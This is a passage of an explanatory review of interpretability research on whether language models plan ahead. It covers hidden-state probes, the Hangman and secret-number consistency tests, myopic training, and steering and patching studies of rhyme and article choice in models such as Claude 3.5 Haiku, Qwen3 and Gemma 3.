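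Experiments suggest that high-entropy tokens matter as a group. Lowering the temperature at these tokens reduced Qwen3-8B's scores much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at the other tokens could produce nonsense. The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers, updating the weights using only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 competition than it did when every token was used, while the 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87 per cent of the high-entropy positions were the same before and after training.

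The way uncertainty changes over a trace also helps predict whether the answer is correct. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* summarised this change with features such as the slope of the uncertainty curve. Across five models and two sets of problems, these features distinguished traces with correct answers from the rest with an AUROC of up to 0.807, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

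### Asking about a choice that nobody can see

Restarting can also test a model's claim that it has already chosen something. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, gave 17 models a scripted conversation in which the user asks the assistant to think of a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and the assistant replies that it has. In 200 separate runs they then asked whether the number was 1, in another 200 whether it was 2, and so on up to 10. For a player who has a number in mind and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to about 1.

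For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they answered "no" to nearly every question. When models answered "yes", the number was often 7. The researchers had written the assistant's claim themselves, so the reasoning models had no earlier trace in which to pick a number.

A total near 1 would not prove that a model had settled on a number, because a model that picked a new number for every question would also have a total of about 1. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 for the numbers 1 to 10, but 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

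Huang and colleagues' second test is less informative. They asked GPT-4o to imagine an object and then answer up to 250 questions comparing it with familiar things, such as an elephant or a cat. The model contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. But it still contradicted itself in 158 when every question named the object it was supposed to have in mind, so most of the failures do not come from lacking a fixed object.

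### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli and colleagues, whose Hangman experiment came up earlier, give a general proof about secrets of this kind. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose reply yₜ depends only on the conversation so far, Hₜ₋₁, and the latest message, xₜ:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The host privately chooses a secret s from at least two options. The rules then fix the correct reply to every message, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Hidden-state consistency requires all the host's replies to fit one secret. Public underdetermination requires the conversation to fit at least one other secret until the rules of the game reveal the answer. By the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both.

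The proof generalises the earlier example of "cat" and "hat". As long as two secrets both fit the conversation, the player can send a message to which the rules require a different reply for each secret. The agent chooses its reply with the same probabilities for either secret, so even a random choice cannot give the required reply with probability 1 in both cases.

In the branching test described earlier, each game had five candidate words, including the revealed one. Baldelli and colleagues distinguished four kinds of failure:

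- In leakage, the model reveals the secret during the game.
- In over-confirmation, it confirms the revealed word and at least one other.
- In state substitution, it denies the revealed word and confirms another.
- In all denial, it rejects every candidate.

No single kind of failure dominated. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, usually denied every candidate. The larger GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several words in Hangman, but when playing a patient with a secret illness it mostly denied every candidate. When the researchers copied the game made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B passed between 8 and 18 per cent of Hangman games whether they copied it after two, four, six or eight turns.

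The proposed remedy is a private note that the model can read at every turn but the user cannot see. The table gives the range of pass rates across the four models.

| What the model receives besides the conversation | Hangman | Patient with a secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Memories retrieved from the conversation (four systems) | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
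| A private note that it decides when to rewrite | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note that a separate step rewrites every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The retrieval systems gave little help in Hangman because they stored only what the players had written, which didn't include the secret word. A private note can contain it, as in "Secret word: planet". Such notes typically took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. Private notes don't contradict the theorem, because an agent that reads one is no longer public-only.

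### A claim without a word behind it

Baldelli and colleagues also tried the game on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025. All three accepted the role of host and told the player whether the word contained an A. Gemini's reasoning summary showed that it chose "GALAXY" in the first turn, but in the second it worked from "JUNGLE" and told the player that there was no A.

ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, produced no visible reasoning before it wrote that it was thinking of a secret word, and it may not have picked one. People who agree to host Hangman write sentences like this, so the network can produce one as a probable continuation of the conversation without selecting a word. It can then draw five blanks, which settles only the word's length, and reply to each guess in a way that fits the board. *Large Language Models*, a page on the website of Imperial College London, describes a model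 that samples its text as maintaining "a whole set of simulacra in superposition". In Hangman, this would mean many possible hosts with different words, some of which are eliminated as the model samples more text.

### Could a model work out the same word every turn?

The theorem rules out fewer agents than its wording suggests. Suppose an agent's weights make it choose "planet" as the secret word every time it reads "Let's play Hangman", and it checks every guess against that word. After the player has guessed A and T, the board shows "_ _ a _ _ t", which also fits "claret". The agent's replies all fit one secret word and the conversation leaves another possible, so the agent meets both conditions even though it reads only the visible conversation.

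The proof assumes that either secret is possible given the same conversation, so it fails for this agent. An agent that always chooses "planet" never has to play as if the word were "claret". It could even vary its choice by using the opening message as a seed, so that "Shall we play Hangman?" led to "claret" instead. The theorem still rules out an agent that chooses freely and keeps to its choice without writing it down.

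A transformer could in principle return to the same word every turn, because the hidden states over the opening message stay in the key-value cache and each later pass could read "planet" from them or compute it again. The models also revealed some words far more often than others. GPT-OSS-120B most often revealed "planet", GPT-OSS-20B "python" and Qwen3-235B "apple", which fits the tendency of post-trained models to repeat a few favourite answers.

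But a model that reliably worked out one word and checked every candidate against it would pass nearly every game, and these models never passed more than 18 per cent when they had only the conversation to go on. A model that favours one word but chooses again for each question would still fail many games. If it picks "planet" with probability 0.8 and each of the other four candidates with probability 0.05, it would give consistent answers in about 52 per cent of games. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.15, the figure would be about 12 per cent. The Hangman pass rates therefore cannot distinguish a model that keeps choosing new words from one that judges each candidate without a word in mind. Huang and colleagues' number test can, because new choices would give a total of about 1, and most of their models had totals near 0.

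### Whether the network represents the alternatives

Resampling measures how strongly the text so far and the model's weights determine the ending, and for many replies they largely determine it from the start. It cannot show whether the network has already computed that ending. If a reply is about to reach "12 × 12 =", almost every continuation may contain "144", even if the network calculates the product only at that point. Similarly, a 60–40 split between two answers does not mean that the hidden states contain an estimate of those odds.

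Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for such an estimate in Llama 3.2 3B. They ran the forking-paths analysis on its replies to ten mathematics questions and trained probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token from the hidden state there. They measured error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The best probes had an error of about 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

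The text alone could account for much of this success, since a half-finished calculation often reveals its likely answer. To test this, Zur and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same replies. These probes had an error of 0.19. The difference suggests that Llama's possible answers are easier to predict from its own hidden states than from the text, but Gemma is also a smaller model and may represent the mathematics less well. The researchers tested the probes on other tokens from the replies used in training. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar outcome distributions, so the low errors may not carry over to new questions.

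In a second experiment, they added a vector to Llama's hidden states to push it towards a chosen answer. In the example they examined most closely, a question about profit and loss, this often worked until the model wrote "loss" at token 114. That token made the wrong answer, "3% loss", much more likely, and after it the vector had almost no effect. The experiment covered only four questions, but it suggests that while the ending is still open, the hidden states can affect which answer the model gives.

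## Reading upcoming text from hidden states

Zur and colleagues' probes estimated where a half-written reply would end. Most research of this kind tests the narrower question of whether the hidden state at one token contains the words the model will write several tokens later.

To train such a probe, researchers choose a layer and a distance k. They run the model over many texts, save the hidden state hₜ at each token, and record which token the model produces k steps later. The simplest probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

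p(token at t + k) = softmax(W hₜ + b)

Training adjusts W and b and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on texts that were not used to train it. Accuracy at a distance of 1 is uninteresting because the model already uses the hidden state to predict the next token, so the real test starts at a distance of 2.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because language is predictable. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next tokens are "New" and "York", and anyone who reads "New" can guess "York". A useful probe must do better than always guessing the most common token, or guessing from a table of which tokens usually follow which. It should also beat a predictor that reads the same text without access to this model's hidden states, as Zur and colleagues' probes on Llama beat those on Gemma. That comparison matters most,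 because a probe is only of interest if the hidden states explicitly represent something that the text only implies.

### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained probes of this kind on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 100,000 positions for training and 1,000 for testing, all where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable passages. From the middle layer, the linear probes identified the second token ahead about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline built from counts of token pairs. For the fourth token ahead, their best accuracy was about 15 per cent.

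The researchers also moved single hidden states into unrelated prompts. They took the state at "in" from the Madison Square Garden sentence, substituted it for the last state of a prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let GPT-J continue. This worked best when they replaced the words of the prompt with ten vectors trained for the purpose. Accuracy then exceeded 48 per cent for the second token and was still 47 per cent for the fourth.

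The transplant tests also supplied the tokens in between, so these figures can't be compared with those of the linear probes. To produce "York", GPT-J had the word "New" as well as the transplanted state, while the linear probe had only the state at "in". The steady accuracy at greater distances therefore doesn't show that one hidden state contains the fourth token as clearly as the second. Accuracy was much higher in predictable passages. For the second token, it was 26 per cent where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 0.3, and 95 per cent where that probability was above 0.9.

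### Prepared in advance or left over

A hidden state can contain information about later words even if the network didn't compute it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for this information. In pre-caching, the network computes something that is useless for the next token but will help later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this also turns out to help later. For example, a network that identifies "accountant" in order to choose "an" fits the breadcrumbs explanation, because the same information then helps it produce the noun. Working out a rhyme at the start of a line, when the rhyme has no bearing on the next word, is pre-caching.

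Ordinary training can teach pre-caching because an error at one token also adjusts the computation at the earlier tokens the model attended to. Wu and colleagues prevented this with "myopic" training, in which the model can still use earlier hidden states to predict later tokens, but errors in those predictions don't adjust the computation that produced the states. If the myopic model predicts worse than an ordinary one, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

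They first built a task that rewards it. At each position n, a small transformer receives a random number xₙ and a flag, which is 1 with probability p. The correct output is

yₙ = xₙ if the flag is 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if the flag is 1

The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add the sines up later, although a sine is of no use at the position where it is computed. With p at 0.3, the ordinary two-layer model had an error of 0.003 on the paper's scale. The myopic model's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model did far better than the myopic one even with p at 0.01, when any given sine has about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary model's hidden state at position n. Since xₙ has almost no linear relation to sin(10xₙ), the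 network, not the probe, must have computed the sine.

The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on passages of 64 tokens and measured their loss, the average of −ln p for the correct token. The loss was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic model, and 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier hidden states at all. Access to earlier tokens therefore reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of that reduction. In a model of this size, most of the information in hidden states that helps predict later tokens is a by-product of predicting the next one.

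Larger models appear to prepare more. The researchers further trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways, and myopic training hurt performance more in the larger models. Even the largest is small by current standards, so the experiment indicates the direction of the trend but not how much today's models prepare.

### Post-trained models are easier to read

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens from the hidden states of two versions of Llama 2 7B, the base model and one post-trained with human feedback. When each model wrote its own text, the probes were more accurate on the post-trained model.

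They attribute this to the post-trained model writing more predictable text. When post-trained models continued their own writing, the most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. Post-trained models also reuse long phrases. In 100 replies to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 replies on average. Li and colleagues suggest that such phrases serve as an implicit blueprint for the reply.

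The probe results support this suggestion only weakly, because a stock phrase is easy to predict whether or not the network represents it early. The base model's hidden states also predicted the post-trained model's text better than the post-trained model's hidden states predicted the base model's text. If the advantage came mainly from plans inside the post-trained model, the base model's hidden states should not have helped so much.

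### How far ahead the information reaches

A more recent method avoids training a probe to predict later tokens. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the mutual information between the hidden states of the prompt and those at later tokens. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

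It is 0 when A and B are independent. If each takes two equally common values and they always match, it is 1 bit.

The researchers trained a separate network to compress the hidden states of the whole prompt into one code from a fixed list, and another to do the same for the final hidden state at each later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. The compressing networks were trained only to reconstruct hidden states, so they could not learn to predict the continuation. Compression is necessary because the complete hidden states determine the prompt, and under greedy decoding the prompt determines the reply. Without compression, the result would show nothing about what the language model had computed.

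Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models that looked ahead by different distances in different tasks. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information ten tokens later was about a fifth of its value at the first generated token. In a path-finding task, it stayed high and sometimes rose. When the correct path had two intermediate points between the start and the goal, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also note that the arrows leave less uncertainty about the later point.

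Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, so the researchers could also look for the correct path that the model did not write. The prompt's hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with this path as with the decoy when the paths were short, but only 1.45 times as much when they were longer. The prompt contains the connections of all three paths, so the difference must come from how the network processes them.

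These models did better than those of Bachmann and Nagarajan, which never learned to choose the right first step. With ordinary next-token training, they wrote a correct short path 92 per cent of the time. On longer paths they succeeded 60 per cent of the time, which may be no better than chance. In the paper's sample graph, a wrong branch also leaves the start. If every graph has two right branches and one wrong one, a model that picked a branch at random and followed it would succeed about 67 per cent of the time.

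### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a paragraph from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the blank line separating it from the previous paragraph. One method inserted these states into a copy of the model that had no other text and let it write. The other trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that summarises a paragraph, and a separate decoder turned that vector into words.

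The table compares the results with text that the model wrote from other starting points. Similarity is the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the meaning of each text. A second language model judged subject and detail.

| Starting point | Similarity to the original paragraph | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line only | 0.20 | 4% | not given |
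| Hidden states placed in an empty context | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Hidden states read by the trained map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | not given | 17% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The hidden states at the break were thus about as informative as five tokens of the paragraph. The trained map usually found the general subject but rarely the details. Reading an outline of the whole reply from the hidden states just after the prompt worked less well. The subject matched at least moderately in 54 per cent of the outlines, and only 24 per cent shared even basic details.

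The next paragraph's topic also appears in the hidden states late, around the paragraph break. Pochinkov and colleagues took hidden states from around the break in Gemma 2 9B, placed them in an empty context and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers take this as moderate evidence that the model attends mostly to the paragraph it is writing. But in a related test, the prompt asked for a paragraph on cleaning a house and then one on another topic. With such a prompt, the model doesn't have to carry the second topic through the first paragraph, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt at the break.

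### Before the first token

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, placed their probes at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the corresponding base models. Their small nonlinear probes had to predict six properties of the coming reply:

- its length in tokens;
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution;
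- which of four animals a story would introduce;
- which of five answers the model would choose after a short explanation;
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth.

The probes beat chance on all six and did better on the post-trained models. They also worked, though less accurately, when trained on one dataset and tested on another. In tests of length and animal choice on models with up to 72 billion parameters, the probes were more accurate on the larger models in each family.

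Beating chance is easy here because the prompt gives clues about the reply. A question about the global importance of oceans is likely to get a long reply, and a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a frog than a parrot. A classifier that read only the prompt might predict much of this, so the scores don't establish how much the network had already computed about its reply.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before generating them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and those of most post-trained models were only slightly better. The probes did far better, so the hidden states contained information about length that was missing from the models' own estimates. However, the probes had the advantage of being trained on measured lengths, while the base models saw only a few examples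 and the post-trained models saw none.

For two of the properties, the researchers tracked the probes' accuracy through the reply. It began high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, which they interpret as a general plan followed by local, token-by-token writing. The dip could also come from the method. They used probes trained on hidden states from the prompt, which will miss the same information if the network represents it differently in mid-reply.

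The multiple-choice task is a small test of whether probes can read a model's answer before it writes its reasoning. The prompt told the model to explain its choice in one short sentence before selecting an option. One question was where Sammy might go to be where the people are, with "populated areas" among the options. The probes predicted the choice from the hidden states for the prompt more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance. In many cases, then, the answer was at least partly settled before the model gave its reason.

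This result does not extend automatically to long reasoning traces. A network can probably answer the question about Sammy in one forward pass, but if a problem requires more dependent steps than one pass allows, the answer cannot be in the hidden states before the trace begins. Dong and colleagues also used greedy decoding. Under sampling, when more than one outcome is still possible, a probe at the prompt can at most estimate the probability of each.

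### As the model's own text accumulates

Later words can become easier to predict as a reply grows. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses under greedy decoding, starting from different numbers. The researchers then used linear regression to predict later guesses from earlier hidden states.

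Predictability fell sharply with distance. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, which reaches the third guess ahead, it rose as the sequence went on. R², the share of the variation in the guesses that the regression accounts for, reached nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1 for Qwen. Yan and colleagues think the model is uncertain what to write at first because a prompt written by a person differs from the text a model produces. As the model's own output fills the context, they argue, the uncertainty shrinks and its plan becomes stable.

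The researchers chose random guesses so that one number would not simply follow from the last, but asking for randomness does not guarantee it. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetition, and if the guesses settle into a cycle, a regression can predict the third guess ahead from the current position in the cycle. The R² values also need caution because they appear to measure how well the regression fits the same examples used to fit it. There were only 69 examples at each position, and the hidden states contained 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. A regression with so many inputs can fit 69 values closely without being able to predict new ones.

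Their second experiment gives the explanation mixed support. The models continued 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and then, in a new run, 64 numbers they had generated themselves. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own, as the explanation predicts. But when the true mean was 30, Llama's first number was less accurate after its own samples than after the real ones. Qwen showed no statistically significant difference for any of the seven means.

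### Readable but perhaps unused

The main objection to all these probes is that the probe, rather than the network, may be making the prediction. Suppose a model has read "0, 2, 4, 6". To write "8", the network needs the last number and the difference between neighbours, so its hidden state contains 6 and 2. A linear probe can then predict the later numbers perfectly by calculating 6 + 2 × 2 = 10 and 6 + 3 × 2 = 12, even if the network has computed nothing beyond 8. Restricting probes to linear maps does not solve the problem, because this calculation is linear. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge the same danger for their trained map, which might produce a plan from correlations when the network has no plan.

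This objection could explain why the linear probes in *Future Lens* did slightly better than counts of token pairs, and much of what Dong and colleagues and Yan and colleagues found. It does not explain the sine experiment, where the probe could not do the calculation. It also does not easily explain the path-finding result, because the compressing networks never learned to predict a path and the decoy controlled for what was in the prompt. The transplants into ordinary prompts and empty contexts used no trained probe, so when Llama wrote on the right subject from hidden states alone, its own layers had extracted the subject.

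Even information that the network has computed may not affect what it writes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes found features that a model did not use for its task. In the number sequence, the hidden state at "6" might really contain "10", but the network could not use it and instead compute "10" again after writing "8". Probes that predict a coming rhyme, or whether an answer will be correct, may likewise detect information that the network does not use.

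Wu and colleagues' comparison comes closest to showing that models use stored information about upcoming text, since blocking the training signal for preparation made later predictions worse. But it compares differently trained models and cannot identify which information helped with a particular word. The transplants show that a network can write from a stored topic when it has no other information to use. In the original conversation, it also has the prompt and all the preceding text, and it might write the same paragraph without the stored topic.

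## Changing a model's internal plan and watching the text change

Changing a hidden state during generation can show whether the network uses the information in it. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so a consistent change in the text must come from the altered state.

### Ways to change a hidden state

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state during generation. Suppose researchers want a model to rhyme with "pain" after a line that ends in "sick". They run it on many lines with each ending, average the hidden states at the same position, and add the difference:

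h ← h + m (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

The number m sets the strength of the push. Patching instead copies a hidden state from one run into another. If the state at "fear" replaces the state at "fright" and the next line ends in "appear", the copied state has changed the rhyme.

Ablation removes one piece of information, usually by setting it to zero. For that, researchers need to know which part of the network's activity represents, say, a rabbit. Individual numbers in the network usually contribute to many unrelated concepts, so researchers train an auxiliary network called a transcoder. It takes the input h of one of the model's operations and reproduces the output through a longer list of numbers z, called features:

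z = f(W₁h + b₁), output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Training keeps most features at zero on any given text, and those that remain active often match a recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. They then calculate how strongly each feature raises or lowers later ones and draw the main connections from the prompt to the next token as a feature circuit. This circuit is a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder copies the model imperfectly. Researchers test the hypothesis by changing the features in the model itself.

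### A carrot and a rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to write the second. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" under greedy decoding.

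The model could have improvised this line by writing sensible words until the end and only then choosing one that rhymed. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers expected this and had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

Researchers traced the circuit backwards from "rabbit" using a transcoder with 30 million features. An important part of the circuit was at the line break, before the second line began. Features at the word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to end the line with that word.

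The researchers tested this circuit by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model tended to write a line that ended in "green" and made sense but didn't rhyme. They also tried this replacement at other tokens, one at a time, but it affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

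The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the circuit that produced "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison. Both versions of the line begin "His hunger was", so in this example the planned word changed the wording only from the fourth word on.

Lindsey and colleagues examined only this couplet in such detail. They also tested 25 randomly chosen poems by adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

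The 70 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often Claude plans, because adding a word shows only that the network can write towards it. Suppressing "rabbit" shows that the network was already using that word. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. The researchers also report that their circuits give a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and describe their published examples as a biased sample.

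### Small words that depend on later ones

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, requires that an internal representation of a word cause the model to write that word somewhere after the next token. The second, backward planning, requires that the representation also cause the model to write words that prepare for it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model can write "is" without representing "Austin", so this example would probably meet only the first condition.

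Their simplest test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", on which the invented accountant calculation earlier was based. They ran many such sentences through five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Every model chose "a" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was correct. Only the largest chose "an" that often when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar test with "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could calculate the number but had difficulty making the verb fit it before they had written it, and produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

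In the largest model's circuits, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". The researchers set such features to zero in sentences the models had completed correctly. This lowered the probability of the correct article when it was "an" but had little effect when it was "a". When they multiplied the features by five in sentences the models had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

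Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When they boosted these features while holding all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker and did harm as often as good, so most of it must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". They also considered whether the network treats "an accountant" as one long word, but they found similar planning features for "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is much less plausible.

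In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested the same kind of dependence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered the model from one noun towards the other by applying a vector to a single token at the end of the question. In all 23 models, this changed how often the answer contained each noun and shifted the article to match. But when a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other noun produced it much less often than asking a question about it did.

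They also asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. The model normally continued "Now there" with "are 3". Steering towards 1 changed the number in only 9 per cent of cases on average, but on the question about keys it produced "is" in 93 per cent of answers and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers inserted "is" without steering, the model never followed it with "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number the model was about to give, as well as the verb.

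### Planning a sound or planning a word

A rhyme may have to shape a whole line, unlike an article, which comes just before its noun. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. Its circuits showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal that a line of verse is about to end directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought in the rhyming sound.

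The researchers then weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then let the model complete each with steering still on. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, that line should have produced the rhyme more often than the original line. It did not, although the results for the two largest models leaned slightly in the expected direction.

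In a few couplets, the larger models prepared for a word a short phrase before writing it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers then used such features to steer models as the models continued simple children's stories. The larger models often built a fitting phrase around the word, but the result depended heavily on the strength of steering.

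Maar and colleagues found more evidence of backward planning. They steered models from one rhyming sound to another, using ten sounds in all, at the last word of the first line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. In one example, steering changed Gemma 2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, turned steering off, and had the models complete the second line. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and nearly as often for lines written under steering as for ordinary ones.

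Hanna and Ameisen keep steering the model towards the rhyme and measure whether the new wording adds anything, while Maar and colleagues stop steering and measure whether the wording alone favours the rhyme. A weak preparation could show up in Maar and colleagues' test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's. Maar and colleagues' test might also detect a shared topic. If the lines used to build the vector for "-ight" mention darkness unusually often, steering could make the next line more about darkness, and "night" would then fit even if the model hadn't prepared a rhyme.

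Claude had features for "rabbit" itself, but the open models seem to represent mainly a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the last word between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they changed its probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Representing mainly a sound may explain some of the difference in backward planning, because a sound leaves many endings open, whereas "rabbit" needs a sentence that can end with an animal.

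A model can also rhyme without planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that met their criteria for planning. Features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to", combined to produce "habit". Features for "habit" itself affected the text only at the last step.

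### Where the network keeps the rhyme

Steering at the last word of the first line gives results that are hard to interpret. If steering makes the state at "brick" resemble the state at "pain", the model may attend back to that state from the end of the second line and rhyme with "pain" instead. That result would show that steering changed the model's record of the first line, not that the model had planned the second. The line break is a better place to test, because any rhyme information there must have come from earlier tokens.

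Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all their models by steering at the last word, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word in Claude. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined both positions in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using probes to find where the rhyme was readable and patching to find where the model used it.

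Probes trained on ordinary text became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did about as well as guessing from overall word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it much better than that. In the largest model of each family, they also did better than probes one token later. Information about the rhyme was therefore concentrated at the line break, where it was most useful.

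To test whether the models used it, Ma and Rui ran pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied hidden states from one run into the other and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's first line. The table shows the results of replacing the states in all layers at one position.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
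|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. The others mainly relied on the last word, even when a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break. When the researchers replaced the states at the last word in Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B with states from an unrelated sentence or with zeros, the models did not produce the other rhyme, so disruption alone does not explain the effect.

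Patching one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B showed that information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Changing the model's state at the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where changing the state at the line break began to work. The transfer depended mostly on five attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the model produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time. Replacing the whole state at the line break in the best single layer produced it 63 per cent of the time.

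These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, and for that layer the rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. A steering experiment with many more prompts found the same difference between the largest models of the three families. The near-zero results at the line break don't prove that the other models make no use of it, because the original rhyming word was still available to them. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. A model may likewise use the line break as a secondary source, and patching there might not show it.

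### Planning in code

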